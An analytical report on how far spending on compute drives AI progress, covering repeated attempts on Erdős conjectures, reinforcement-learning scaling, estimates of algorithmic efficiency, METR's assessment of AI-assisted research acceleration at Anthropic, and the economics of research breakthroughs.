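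A method that makes an attempt ten times more likely to succeed cuts the cost of a solution by 90%. More spending can make up for a low chance of success by buying more attempts, but it can't make up for a chance of zero. An average success rate may not distinguish the two cases. A model that solves 2% of problems overall may have a 2% chance on each one, or it may solve the same two in every hundred every time and have no chance on the others.

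Real results often fall between the two. GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 FrontierMath Tier 4 problems (13%) in each of two runs, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. If its chance of success were the same on every problem, it should have solved about 11 different problems across the two runs. It solved eight, because four of the six it solved in the second run were ones it had already solved in the first.

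### Unsolved problems on a fixed budget

Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each of 68 conjectures associated with Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August 2026 (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the main website on Erdős's problems, picked those he thought most difficult and interesting. Each attempt was limited to $300 and 72 hours, and the model had to write a complete proof or disproof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, and the other four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5) solved none.

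Astra also made further attempts, many with larger budgets. Across all attempts, it solved five conjectures for more than $220,000 in total, compared with two for roughly $20,000 in the original test. Spending about 11 times as much produced two and a half times as many solutions.

| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
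| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | None | 0 of 172 | |

*GPT-6 Astra's attempts on Erdős conjectures in Epoch AI's tests.*

The first conjecture dates from 1931, and Erdős called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of whole numbers, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, in which every selection has a different total. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that the fraction can be as small as one likes if n is large enough. It succeeded in two of four attempts, so paying for another attempt at this conjecture was a reasonable bet.

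On most of the others it was not. If the 172 failed attempts were independent, they suggest an average success rate of no more than about 1.7%. The rate could be much lower, and zero for some conjectures. The experiment was not a systematic test of larger budgets, because the settings varied and some of the money went to solving conjecture 74 again.

The test may understate what Astra can do, because a model could find a correct argument and run out of money before writing it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of the unit-distance result from May. OpenAI's proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because Lean's library lacked a theorem that the proof used.

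*FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that 17 of the 68 conjectures had been solved by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release, which used an unreleased model. OpenAI says its average result took only about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If so, the model probably succeeded where Astra had failed because it was a better model, rather than because it used more computing power per problem. OpenAI hasn't said how it improved the model, so the gains could have come from more training compute, new methods or both.

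### Does the training add ability?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. If it only improves reliability, pretraining sets the limit on what a model can solve, and spending more on reinforcement learning alone will eventually stop helping.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared open models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the original versions usually solved more problems at least once when given hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly made models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but also made some rare solutions harder to find.

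For example, suppose an untrained model solves one problem in 5% of attempts and another in 1%, while the trained one solves the first in 90% and never solves the second. On a single attempt, the average success rate rises from 3% to 45%. But with 1,000 attempts at each problem, the untrained model will almost certainly solve both, and the trained one will solve only the first. Cobbe and colleagues had seen a similar effect in 2021 with ordinary training on worked solutions. As training continued, their model kept improving on single attempts, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 attempts fell.

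Counting a problem as solved if any one of many attempts succeeds is a generous standard. Even random guessing would hit the right answer to an AIME question at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen et al., 2025) counted an attempt as correct only if another model also judged its reasoning correct. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on AIME problems at every number of attempts tested.

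Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, argued that earlier experiments had stopped training too soon. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, and it learned to solve some problems that the original model had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the original model had been weakest. This is good evidence that the training can add abilities, at least in a small model trained on varied tasks, but it doesn't show that developers can keep adding them indefinitely.

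It may not matter much to a firm that wants solutions whether training gives a model new abilities or makes its existing ones more reliable. If training raises the success rate on a problem from one in a million to one in ten, the original model could in principle have solved it, but nobody would have paid for the attempts needed.

### How the returns scale

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied how far extra spending on this training improves a model. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours and found that scores followed an S-shaped curve:

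R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

- R(C) is the success rate after training with compute C, and R₀ is the rate before training.
- A is the highest rate that the curve approaches.
- C_mid is the compute that brings half of the possible gain.
- B determines how steeply the curve rises.

If B is 1, using ten times C_mid in compute brings 91% of the possible gain, and using a hundred times brings 99%. The middle of the curve is nearly straight when each step along the horizontal axis is a tenfold increase in compute. Amodei may therefore be right that each tenfold increase has added about the same number of points so far, even if the gains later shrink.

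Like the scaling laws for pretraining, the curve helps a firm plan its spending. The researchers fitted it to the first half of a 100,000-GPU-hour run, and it predicted the second half well. More compute moved a model along its curve, but some changes in method raised the ceiling. In one experiment, calculating the model's final step at higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Other changes mainly affected how quickly a model approached its ceiling.

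A larger base model also had a higher limit on its scores, so spending on pretraining can raise that limit too. The study covered a few models and mostly mathematical problems, and leading companies may have better unpublished methods. Its results still suggest that a firm whose scores are levelling off should look for a better method or base model before paying for more of the same training.

### Work without an automatic check

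In 2025 IEEE Spectrum reported that training models mainly on tasks a program can grade tended to make them treat easy questions as hard ones, and that the extra reasoning sometimes made their answers worse.

Early evidence suggested that the gains carry over unevenly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results* noted in 2024 that o1 did very well on AIME but had only modest scores on ARC-AGI. Later reasoning models did much better on the ARC-AGI puzzles, though answers to those puzzles are also easy to check. The best model may differ even between two fields with automatic checks. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's combined measure of mathematics but came behind Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's measure of software engineering. The companies may have concentrated on different skills.

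When no program can check the work, developers can train a model to judge it. In the last stage of R1's reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used models trained to predict what people prefer. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* suggests that this was feasible only because earlier stages, including one that relied on automatic checks, had made R1's reasoning more robust. A model trained to judge work can also have the same weakness as the verifier that Cobbe and colleagues built. As developers use it to reward more attempts, they have more chances to reward a convincing mistake.

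The approach can work for mathematical proofs in ordinary language. To build DeepSeekMath-V2, published in November 2025, DeepSeek trained a verifier on proofs that experts had graded. It then used the verifier to train a model that writes proofs, and this model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad.

Models have also had some success with new research questions whose answers only people could assess. In the second round of First Proof, in 2026, the organisers ran four AI systems on ten problems, and thirty experts reviewed the 39 proofs without knowing their source. Adamczewski and Bloom report that seven of the ten problems had at least one proof that received a passing grade. The referees also considered originality, clarity and the accuracy of citations. But the problems were all mathematical, so the results are little evidence of how well models would do at business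 strategy or fiction.

Lean verified OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, but Moshkovitz found it almost unreadable, which shows that correctness can improve without other qualities improving too. Both judgments are about the same proof, so the difficulty of the subject can't explain the difference. However, OpenAI may not have tried very hard to make the paper clear.

Firms can also pay people to check results. If an expert could grade a proof in an hour for $100, a million grades would cost $100 million, a tiny part of what the largest firms spend, and would take 500 experts about a year of full-time work. The experts would also sometimes disagree. This might be practical for proofs or short reports, but it would be much harder for a business plan, because it may take years to find out whether the plan was good.

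Even in mathematics, where Lean can verify a model's proofs, some important work has no obvious check, such as deciding which statements are worth proving. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their test measures whether a model can solve problems, not whether it can find good ones. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says he often finds it much harder to work out what the crucial intermediate results should be than to prove them.

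## How much of AI progress overall comes from compute?

In mathematics, researchers have measured the effects of single changes, such as better training text or more attempts at each problem. To divide AI progress as a whole between compute and methods, they collect results from many models built over several years and estimate how much compute each level of performance required. Most of these estimates imply that compute accounts for about half to three-quarters of the progress. More recent work suggests that progress can't be divided cleanly between the two, because the most valuable methods have been those whose benefits come at large scale.

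### How researchers divide the credit

In some fields of computing, researchers can separate the effects of better software and better hardware fairly easily by running new software on old machines. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of programs that look for a way to make a long logical formula true. Programs from 2019 running on 1999-era hardware solved about as many problems as programs from the early 2000s running on 2019 hardware, so software and hardware improvements contributed about equally over those twenty years.

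Retraining today's largest language models on the hardware of 2012 isn't practical, so researchers estimate efficiency instead. If a new method reaches the same performance as an old one with a third of the compute, it is three times as efficient. They then define

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency gain

A model trained with 10²⁴ operations using the new method has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁴, because the old method would need that many operations to match it.

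Since the two factors multiply, researchers usually compare them on a logarithmic scale, where the logarithms add up to the total. This also suits scaling laws, in which each tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible error by about the same percentage. If compute grows by a factor c each year and efficiency by a factor e, compute's share of the growth is

log c / (log c + log e)

If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold, and compute's share of that growth is log 5 / log 15, or 59%. If efficiency grows sixfold instead, the share is log 5 / log 30, or 47%. Threefold and sixfold are both published estimates of the efficiency gain, so it is uncertain whether compute contributes more than half.

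Researchers often divide a rise in test scores among its causes using Shapley values, a technique from game theory that averages each cause's contribution over the possible orders in which the changes could have been made. For example, the largest version of Minerva, Google's mathematics model, scored 32.1 points higher on the MATH benchmark than the smallest PaLM model, and the two differed in both size and training on mathematical text. Size accounts for 7.3 of those points if the model is enlarged first, but 19.5 if the text is added first. The average is 13.4 points for size, which leaves 18.7 for the text.

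### Estimates from image recognition and language

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, applied Shapley values to ImageNet, a test in which a program identifies the main object in a photograph. They collected published results and fitted a formula in which accuracy depends on training compute, the number of training images and the year. The year stands in for better methods, so if a later model was more accurate than an earlier one with the same compute and number of images, they attributed the difference to methods.

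The split varied considerably with the models being compared. Between AlexNet, from 2012, and the later network ResNeXt-101, better methods accounted for 71% of the improvement and compute for 29%. Between AlexNet and ViT-H/14, a very large transformer for images, methods and compute each accounted for 44% and extra data for the other 12%. Over the whole period, the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every nine months. The 95% confidence interval ran from four to 25 months, which means efficiency may have grown anywhere from 1.4-fold to eightfold a year.

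Such estimates also depend on the choice of performance target. An older network can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so better methods seem to have saved little. It might need an impossible amount of compute to reach a hard target, which makes better methods seem to explain nearly all the progress. Erdil and Besiroglu found that this choice alone could change an earlier estimate of the pace of progress by a factor of about ten.

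Ho and colleagues used a similar approach for text. They compared how well about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted Wikipedia articles or the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. They started from the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted to DeepMind's models, and let the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of text grow by a constant percentage each year. They tried about 90 versions of the formula and chose one that did well at predicting results they had held back from the fitting.

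By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to 14 months. The study concluded that growth in compute had contributed more than better methods. However, with compute growing fivefold a year, a five-month halving time would put compute's share slightly below half.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and others, December 2025) used test scores instead of prediction errors. No single benchmark can cover many years, because models soon get near-perfect scores on it. So the researchers gave each model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty, both on the same scale, and linked the two with an S-shaped curve. A model scores about half marks on a benchmark whose difficulty matches its capability. Models that took different tests can be compared as long as other models took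 both. The study estimated that efficiency improved about sixfold a year.

| Source of the efficiency estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024), slow end of interval | 1.8× | 73% |
| Ho and colleagues (2024), central estimate | 2.8× | 61% |
| Ho and colleagues (2024), fast end of interval | 5.3× | 49% |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 47% |

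*Compute's share of growth in effective compute, calculated on a logarithmic scale for compute that grows fivefold a year.*

The two studies' results may differ partly because they measured different things. The 2024 study covers only pretraining, so it leaves out chain-of-thought prompting, reinforcement learning and most of the other methods that raised scores in mathematics. Benchmark scores also reflect those methods.

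The gains from reasoning models are particularly hard to divide between compute and methods. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that reasoning models had improved two to three times as fast as other models on three of four measures. The fourth, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. But developers began using more inference compute, more reinforcement learning and longer written reasoning within the same few months, so a statistical study can't separate the effect of the added compute from the effects of the other two changes.

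### Methods that pay off at large scale

An efficiency gain of 2.8-fold a year compounds to about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the inventions responsible for that gain.

They began with a small modern transformer and removed improvements one at a time, such as a better way of encoding the position of each word. After each change, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements had each saved less than half the compute. Together, including the switch to the transformer, they made training only 7.9 times as efficient, though multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. Adding generous published estimates for untested improvements, such as better training data, brought the total to about 76, which left a gap of nearly 300-fold.

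The likely explanation is that some improvements are worth more in larger models. The researchers trained transformers and LSTMs, which many language models used before transformers, at a range of sizes. An LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. When the researchers extrapolated these trends to the compute that notable models used in 2023, the transformer's advantage was far larger.

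| Innovation | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance of parameters and text | 3.7× | 16% |
| All others included | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

*Extrapolated gains from Gundlach and colleagues, with shares on a logarithmic scale.*

With Chinchilla, Hoffmann and colleagues found a better balance between model size and training data. The change matters little for small models, but following the old advice wastes more compute as models grow. It is one of two innovations whose benefit increases with scale, and together they make up 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could account for. All the gains they could account for still come to a total 6.5 times smaller than the estimated 22,000-fold gain. They suggest that better data, inaccurate extrapolation or many small improvements could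 explain the rest.

This makes it hard to divide the credit between compute and better methods. Suppose a transformer is ten times as efficient as an LSTM at some scale, and that its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. A firm trains transformers with ten times as much compute each year and never changes its methods. Its efficiency relative to the LSTM rises from 10 to 20 to 40. The usual calculation would credit better methods with 23% of the firm's annual growth in effective compute (log 2 / log 20), even though nobody invented anything after the first year. This apparent progress in methods would stop if the firm stopped buying more compute.

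The measured growth in efficiency can therefore depend on the choice of baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger transformers that all use a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the network. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but they are always about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so their growth rate relative to that baseline is zero.

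The earlier studies could not easily have detected this. Training compute for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so later models were usually also larger. A formula in which progress depends on time therefore fits about as well as one in which it depends on scale. Ho and colleagues tested versions in which the benefit of scale could change, and these predicted the held-back results nearly as well as the version they chose. Erdil and Besiroglu were also aware of the problem, and cite an experiment in which a miniature vision transformer performed poorly when given only as much compute as a 1989 image-recognition network.

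The transformer fits this report's definition of a research breakthrough, because matching it with LSTMs at 2023 scale would have taken hundreds of times as much compute. But most of its advantage appeared only after firms paid to train much larger models. There is no single way to divide the improvement between the idea and the money, because either alone would have achieved far less.

A method that would be very valuable in a large model may look unimpressive, or even harmful, when a firm tests it in a small one. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could slow the discovery of better methods as well as their use.

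The exact figures are less certain than the general argument. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, but the researchers extended their curves to the 2023 compute level, which is enough to train a model more than 300 times larger, with about 10 billion parameters, on 200 billion tokens. The two innovations still accounted for most of the gains when the researchers made the difference between the LSTM and transformer curves 25% larger or smaller. However, few people have studied how to train large LSTMs well, and better settings might narrow that difference.

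The study also left better training data out of its 3,360-fold total because the estimates were so uncertain. A revised version cites a September 2026 article by Patel and Han whose title, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, suggests a very different explanation. The study stops at 2023, before reasoning models. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though it made each answer much more expensive.

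### An outside look at Anthropic

Outsiders rarely see the data needed to study this question inside a leading company. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI systems, got much more access than usual and published its results in November 2026 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They saw test scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, headcount, and the use of AI in research. They also interviewed about 15 employees. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

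The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR found that the index rose 1.9 times as fast for Anthropic's models after October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports two possible reasons for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or its models may be less closely fitted to benchmarks than its rivals'.

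Anthropic's earlier estimates depend heavily on where an analyst divides the data. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports that the company's growth rate rose 1.86-fold if the faster period began with Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28-fold if it began with Opus 4.6, a later model. Few models had come out after the second dividing point, so one unusually good model could greatly change the slope.

METR judged overall that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement in other work, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

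#### What caused the acceleration

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research caused most of the acceleration in October 2026, perhaps about 80%. Other causes probably contributed a lot when the acceleration began in late 2025.

The 80% figure is AI assistance's share of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress, not of its total progress. Suppose the index used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 28.5. AI assistance would then account for 80% of the extra 13.5 points, which is 10.8 points, or about 38% of the current total. The other 62% includes whatever ordinary growth in compute and human research contribute. METR's finding about compute is also only about the change in pace. Training compute could still be a major source of progress if it kept growing at its old rate, and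 METR did not publish an estimate of compute's share of overall progress.

The evidence about AI assistance is less direct than the evidence about benchmark scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, employees who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Infobae reports that METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Much of the work also has to wait for experiments to run.

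Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, estimated the effect from the amount of code instead. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He calculated that, if the new code was as good and concise as the old, coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

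Anthropic was allowed to remove non-public information from the published assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Readers therefore have to take the finding about compute and the 80% guess largely on trust. The redacted evidence might not settle the matter either, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

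#### Compute spent on research

Even if METR is right about the causes, the inference compute that Anthropic uses to run Claude as a research assistant also contributed to the acceleration. The finding about training compute doesn't cover this use. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR had data on what the company spent on running AI agents, but the amount isn't public. Claude was also available only because Anthropic had already paid to train it.

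The usual calculation of effective compute leaves out what a firm spends on finding better methods. Suppose a firm spends $10 million running AI agents, and they find a change that halves the cost of training its next model. In the calculation, this counts as a twofold gain in efficiency, all of it from better methods. The result would be the same if human researchers had found the change on $10 million of salaries and experiments. A firm's money can therefore be responsible for much more of its progress than compute's share suggests.

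## Can money buy research breakthroughs?

AI budgets pay for researchers and experiments as well as larger models, so firms may not have to choose between spending and research. Sutskever and LeCun, two leading sceptics of scaling, seem to agree, since both have raised large sums to look for new methods. But a firm can pay for research without getting the breakthrough it wants. How much the money helps depends on how much it speeds up discovery, and on whether researchers use it to try different ideas or all pursue the same one.

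### What research money buys

Epoch AI estimates, from investor documents that journalists saw, that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024. About $500 million of that paid for the final training runs of the models it released, such as GPT-4.5. The rest went on experiments, machine-written training data and models that OpenAI never released. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports a similar pattern at two Chinese companies that disclosed their costs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

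| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

*Estimates from Denain and Wu.*

The OpenAI estimate is rough because the documents included a forecast for the last quarter of 2024 and Epoch AI had to guess how OpenAI spread some of its research costs over several years. The cost of training GPT-4.5 is also uncertain. Multiplying Epoch AI's low estimates for the number of chips, the length of the run and the hourly price gives about $130 million. Its high estimates give about $1.2 billion, which is still less than a quarter of the $5 billion.

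Some of the remaining 90% pays for smaller trials that engineers run to make sure a large training run won't fail. That spending is part of the cost of scaling rather than the search for new methods.

More recent figures don't separate experiments from final training runs. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The article estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude, about five times as much as a year earlier. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

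Pay is a much smaller part of research costs at these companies than elsewhere. Across American R&D, pay makes up about 70% of spending, according to government figures cited in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). OpenAI reportedly spent about $700 million on salaries in 2024, or 12% of its combined spending on salaries and R&D compute. The salary figure excludes shares given to staff but includes the salaries of people who did no research.

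A large budget lets a firm test many ideas at once. A budget of $4.5 billion would pay for 4,500 experiments at $1 million each, and the firm could afford for nearly all of them to fail. Denain and Wu reasoned that firms behind the leaders should need fewer experiments because they can copy what works, and so should spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and without its video models, MiniMax's share is also only about 12%.

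### How discovery responds to extra effort

Economists often model the arrival of new ideas with a formula like this:

rate of discovery = k × (research effort)^λ

Here k reflects how hard the problem is, and λ determines how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate. Economists usually expect λ to be below 1, because teams working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, and some experiments can't start until others have finished. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a version of this formula for AI research and call this loss a "parallelization penalty".

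Suppose that λ is 0.5 and that, at the present level of effort, researchers would take 20 years on average to get around some technical limit. Ten times the effort would multiply the rate of discovery by 10^0.5, or about 3.2, and cut the average wait to about six years. Cutting it to two years would take 100 times the effort.

| λ | Ten times the effort | 100 times the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 11.2 years | 6.3 years |
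| 0.5 | 6.3 years | 2.0 years |
| 0.75 | 3.6 years | 0.6 years |
| 1 | 2.0 years | 0.2 years |

*Average wait for a breakthrough that would take 20 years at the present level of effort.*

The actual wait could be much longer or shorter than the average. If the breakthrough is equally likely to come at any moment, the chance of still waiting after t years is e^(−t/w), where w is the average wait. In the example with λ at 0.5, ten times the effort raises the chance of success within five years from 22% to 55%, so a firm that promised its investors a solution within five years would still miss that deadline almost half the time.

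Nobody has a good estimate of λ for AI research. Spending also isn't the same as research effort, because firms competing for the same few researchers may drive up pay without getting much more research done. The example also assumes that a solution exists and that the extra researchers are looking for it.

Discovery can also get harder as researchers use up the easier ideas. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that, across a range of industries, products and firms, research effort was rising substantially while research productivity fell sharply. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers by the time of the study as in the early 1970s, so each researcher's contribution halved about once a decade over roughly 40 years.

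The doubling continued because research effort grew fast enough to offset falling productivity. This is good evidence that money can keep overcoming technical limits if budgets keep growing. But chip makers were improving a product towards a known target, so their record is weaker evidence about whether money can produce an idea nobody has had.

### Where important methods came from

Huang (2026) writes in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* that a small number of methods, including the transformer and large-scale pretraining, have reshaped AI research over the past decade. Some of the most influential methods came from small teams with little computing power.

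| Method | Year | Team | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 3 people at the University of Toronto | 2 graphics chips for under a week |
| Transformer | 2017 | 8 people, mostly at Google | 8 chips for 3.5 days to train the largest model |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 5 people at Stanford and the University at Buffalo | Main training tests on 8 chips |
| Direct preference optimisation | 2023 | 6 people at Stanford | Models with up to 6 billion parameters |
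| Reasoning through reinforcement learning (DeepSeek-R1) | 2025 | About 200 people at DeepSeek | About $294,000, plus $5.6 million for the base model |

*Team sizes are the numbers of authors on the original papers. The resources exclude salaries and most earlier experiments.*

At $2 per chip-hour, training the largest model in the transformer paper would have cost about $1,300. FlashAttention speeds up attention, the step in which a transformer compares the tokens in a text with one another. It splits the calculation into blocks that fit in a chip's small, fast memory, so it moves far less data and gets the same result. Direct preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers that people have compared, and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. Developers previously had to train a separate scoring model and then use reinforcement learning.

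OpenAI and DeepSeek, both larger organisations, developed models that learn to reason through reinforcement learning, but small teams had already tried a related idea. In 2022 Eric Zelikman and three colleagues had a 6-billion-parameter model write out its reasoning, kept the attempts that reached the right answer and trained the model on them. The large companies showed how much more such training could achieve with a much stronger base model.

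These costs make breakthroughs look cheaper than they are because they leave out the ideas that didn't work. If one research paper in 1,000 leads to a method this useful, and the average paper costs $200,000, finding such a method costs $200 million. The small teams also relied on other people's spending. The Stanford researchers tested direct preference optimisation on models that someone else had pretrained. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the transformer's advantage appeared only after firms had paid to train far larger models.

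A firm or government that wanted more breakthroughs could fund many small teams. One per cent of what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest in 2026 is about $7 billion, enough to give 3,500 teams $2 million each, though finding that many teams with good ideas might be harder than funding them.

### Does computing power limit research?

A firm that wants to speed up its research has to decide how much to spend on researchers and how much on chips for their experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how easily one can replace the other. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, or 27 company-years in all. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period, so they looked at how the firms responded. Their basic model implies that

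research compute per employee ∝ (pay / price of compute)^σ

If σ is above 1, researchers and compute are good substitutes, so researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by choosing their experiments well. If σ is below 1, a shortage of either holds up research. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which means a firm would use about six times as much research compute per employee if the price of compute halved relative to pay.

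They got almost the opposite answer when they assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the best current models. In that version σ was about zero, so hiring more researchers without running more of these experiments would achieve nothing. Needing such large experiments would also make progress harder to buy. If a firm's research compute and the compute for its largest model both grow fourfold, it can run only as many full-size experiments as before.

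The firm could get around this by testing ideas on smaller models. If experiments a thousandth of the size were equally reliable, the firm could run 1,000 times as many. But methods like the transformer can look less valuable in small experiments than they are.

The data are too weak to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one-third of training compute. A different constant ratio would not change their estimates of σ, but a ratio that changed over time could make both wrong. Calculating the price of compute another way also lowers the estimate of 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line. Whitfill and Wu call this result qualitatively similar, but it removes most of the evidence that researchers can easily substitute for compute.

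Other researchers disagree about how serious the shortage of computing power would be if AI systems took over much of the research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes the need for large experiments as one of the strongest objections to the idea that AI could rapidly improve its own software without more hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that limited computing power would slow progress but that "plausible workarounds exist". The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves the question for future research. The answer will affect how much Anthropic can gain from AI assistance, which METR thinks has sped up the company's work.

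### Does success narrow the search?

More research money increases the chance of a breakthrough only if researchers use it to try different things. In the formula, λ falls when researchers crowd onto one idea. If λ fell from 0.5 to 0.25, ten times the effort would cut the 20-year wait to 11 years instead of six. Investors fund some alternatives to language models, but on a much smaller scale. The $1.03 billion that LeCun's company raised is about 0.14% of what the four largest spenders plan to invest in 2026.

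Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* that each big success in AI draws researchers away from the ideas that the next one will need. They analysed 7.2 million computer science papers published between 1990 and 2025. They picked out the ten most distinctive words in each abstract, then used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly each year's papers used these words. The coefficient is zero if every word is equally common and approaches one if a few words account for nearly all the uses. It stayed roughly flat until 2017, when the transformer appeared, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 by 2025. AI's share of the papers rose from 40% to over 55% in the same period.

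Lu and colleagues also found that 54% of researchers' 918,862 changes of field were moves into AI. They divided computer science into only three fields (AI, systems and theory), so this share doesn't necessarily mean a large net shift into AI. If nearly all moves were into or out of AI, and equal numbers went each way, the share would be close to 50%. Still, more researchers moved into AI than out of it in every year of the study.

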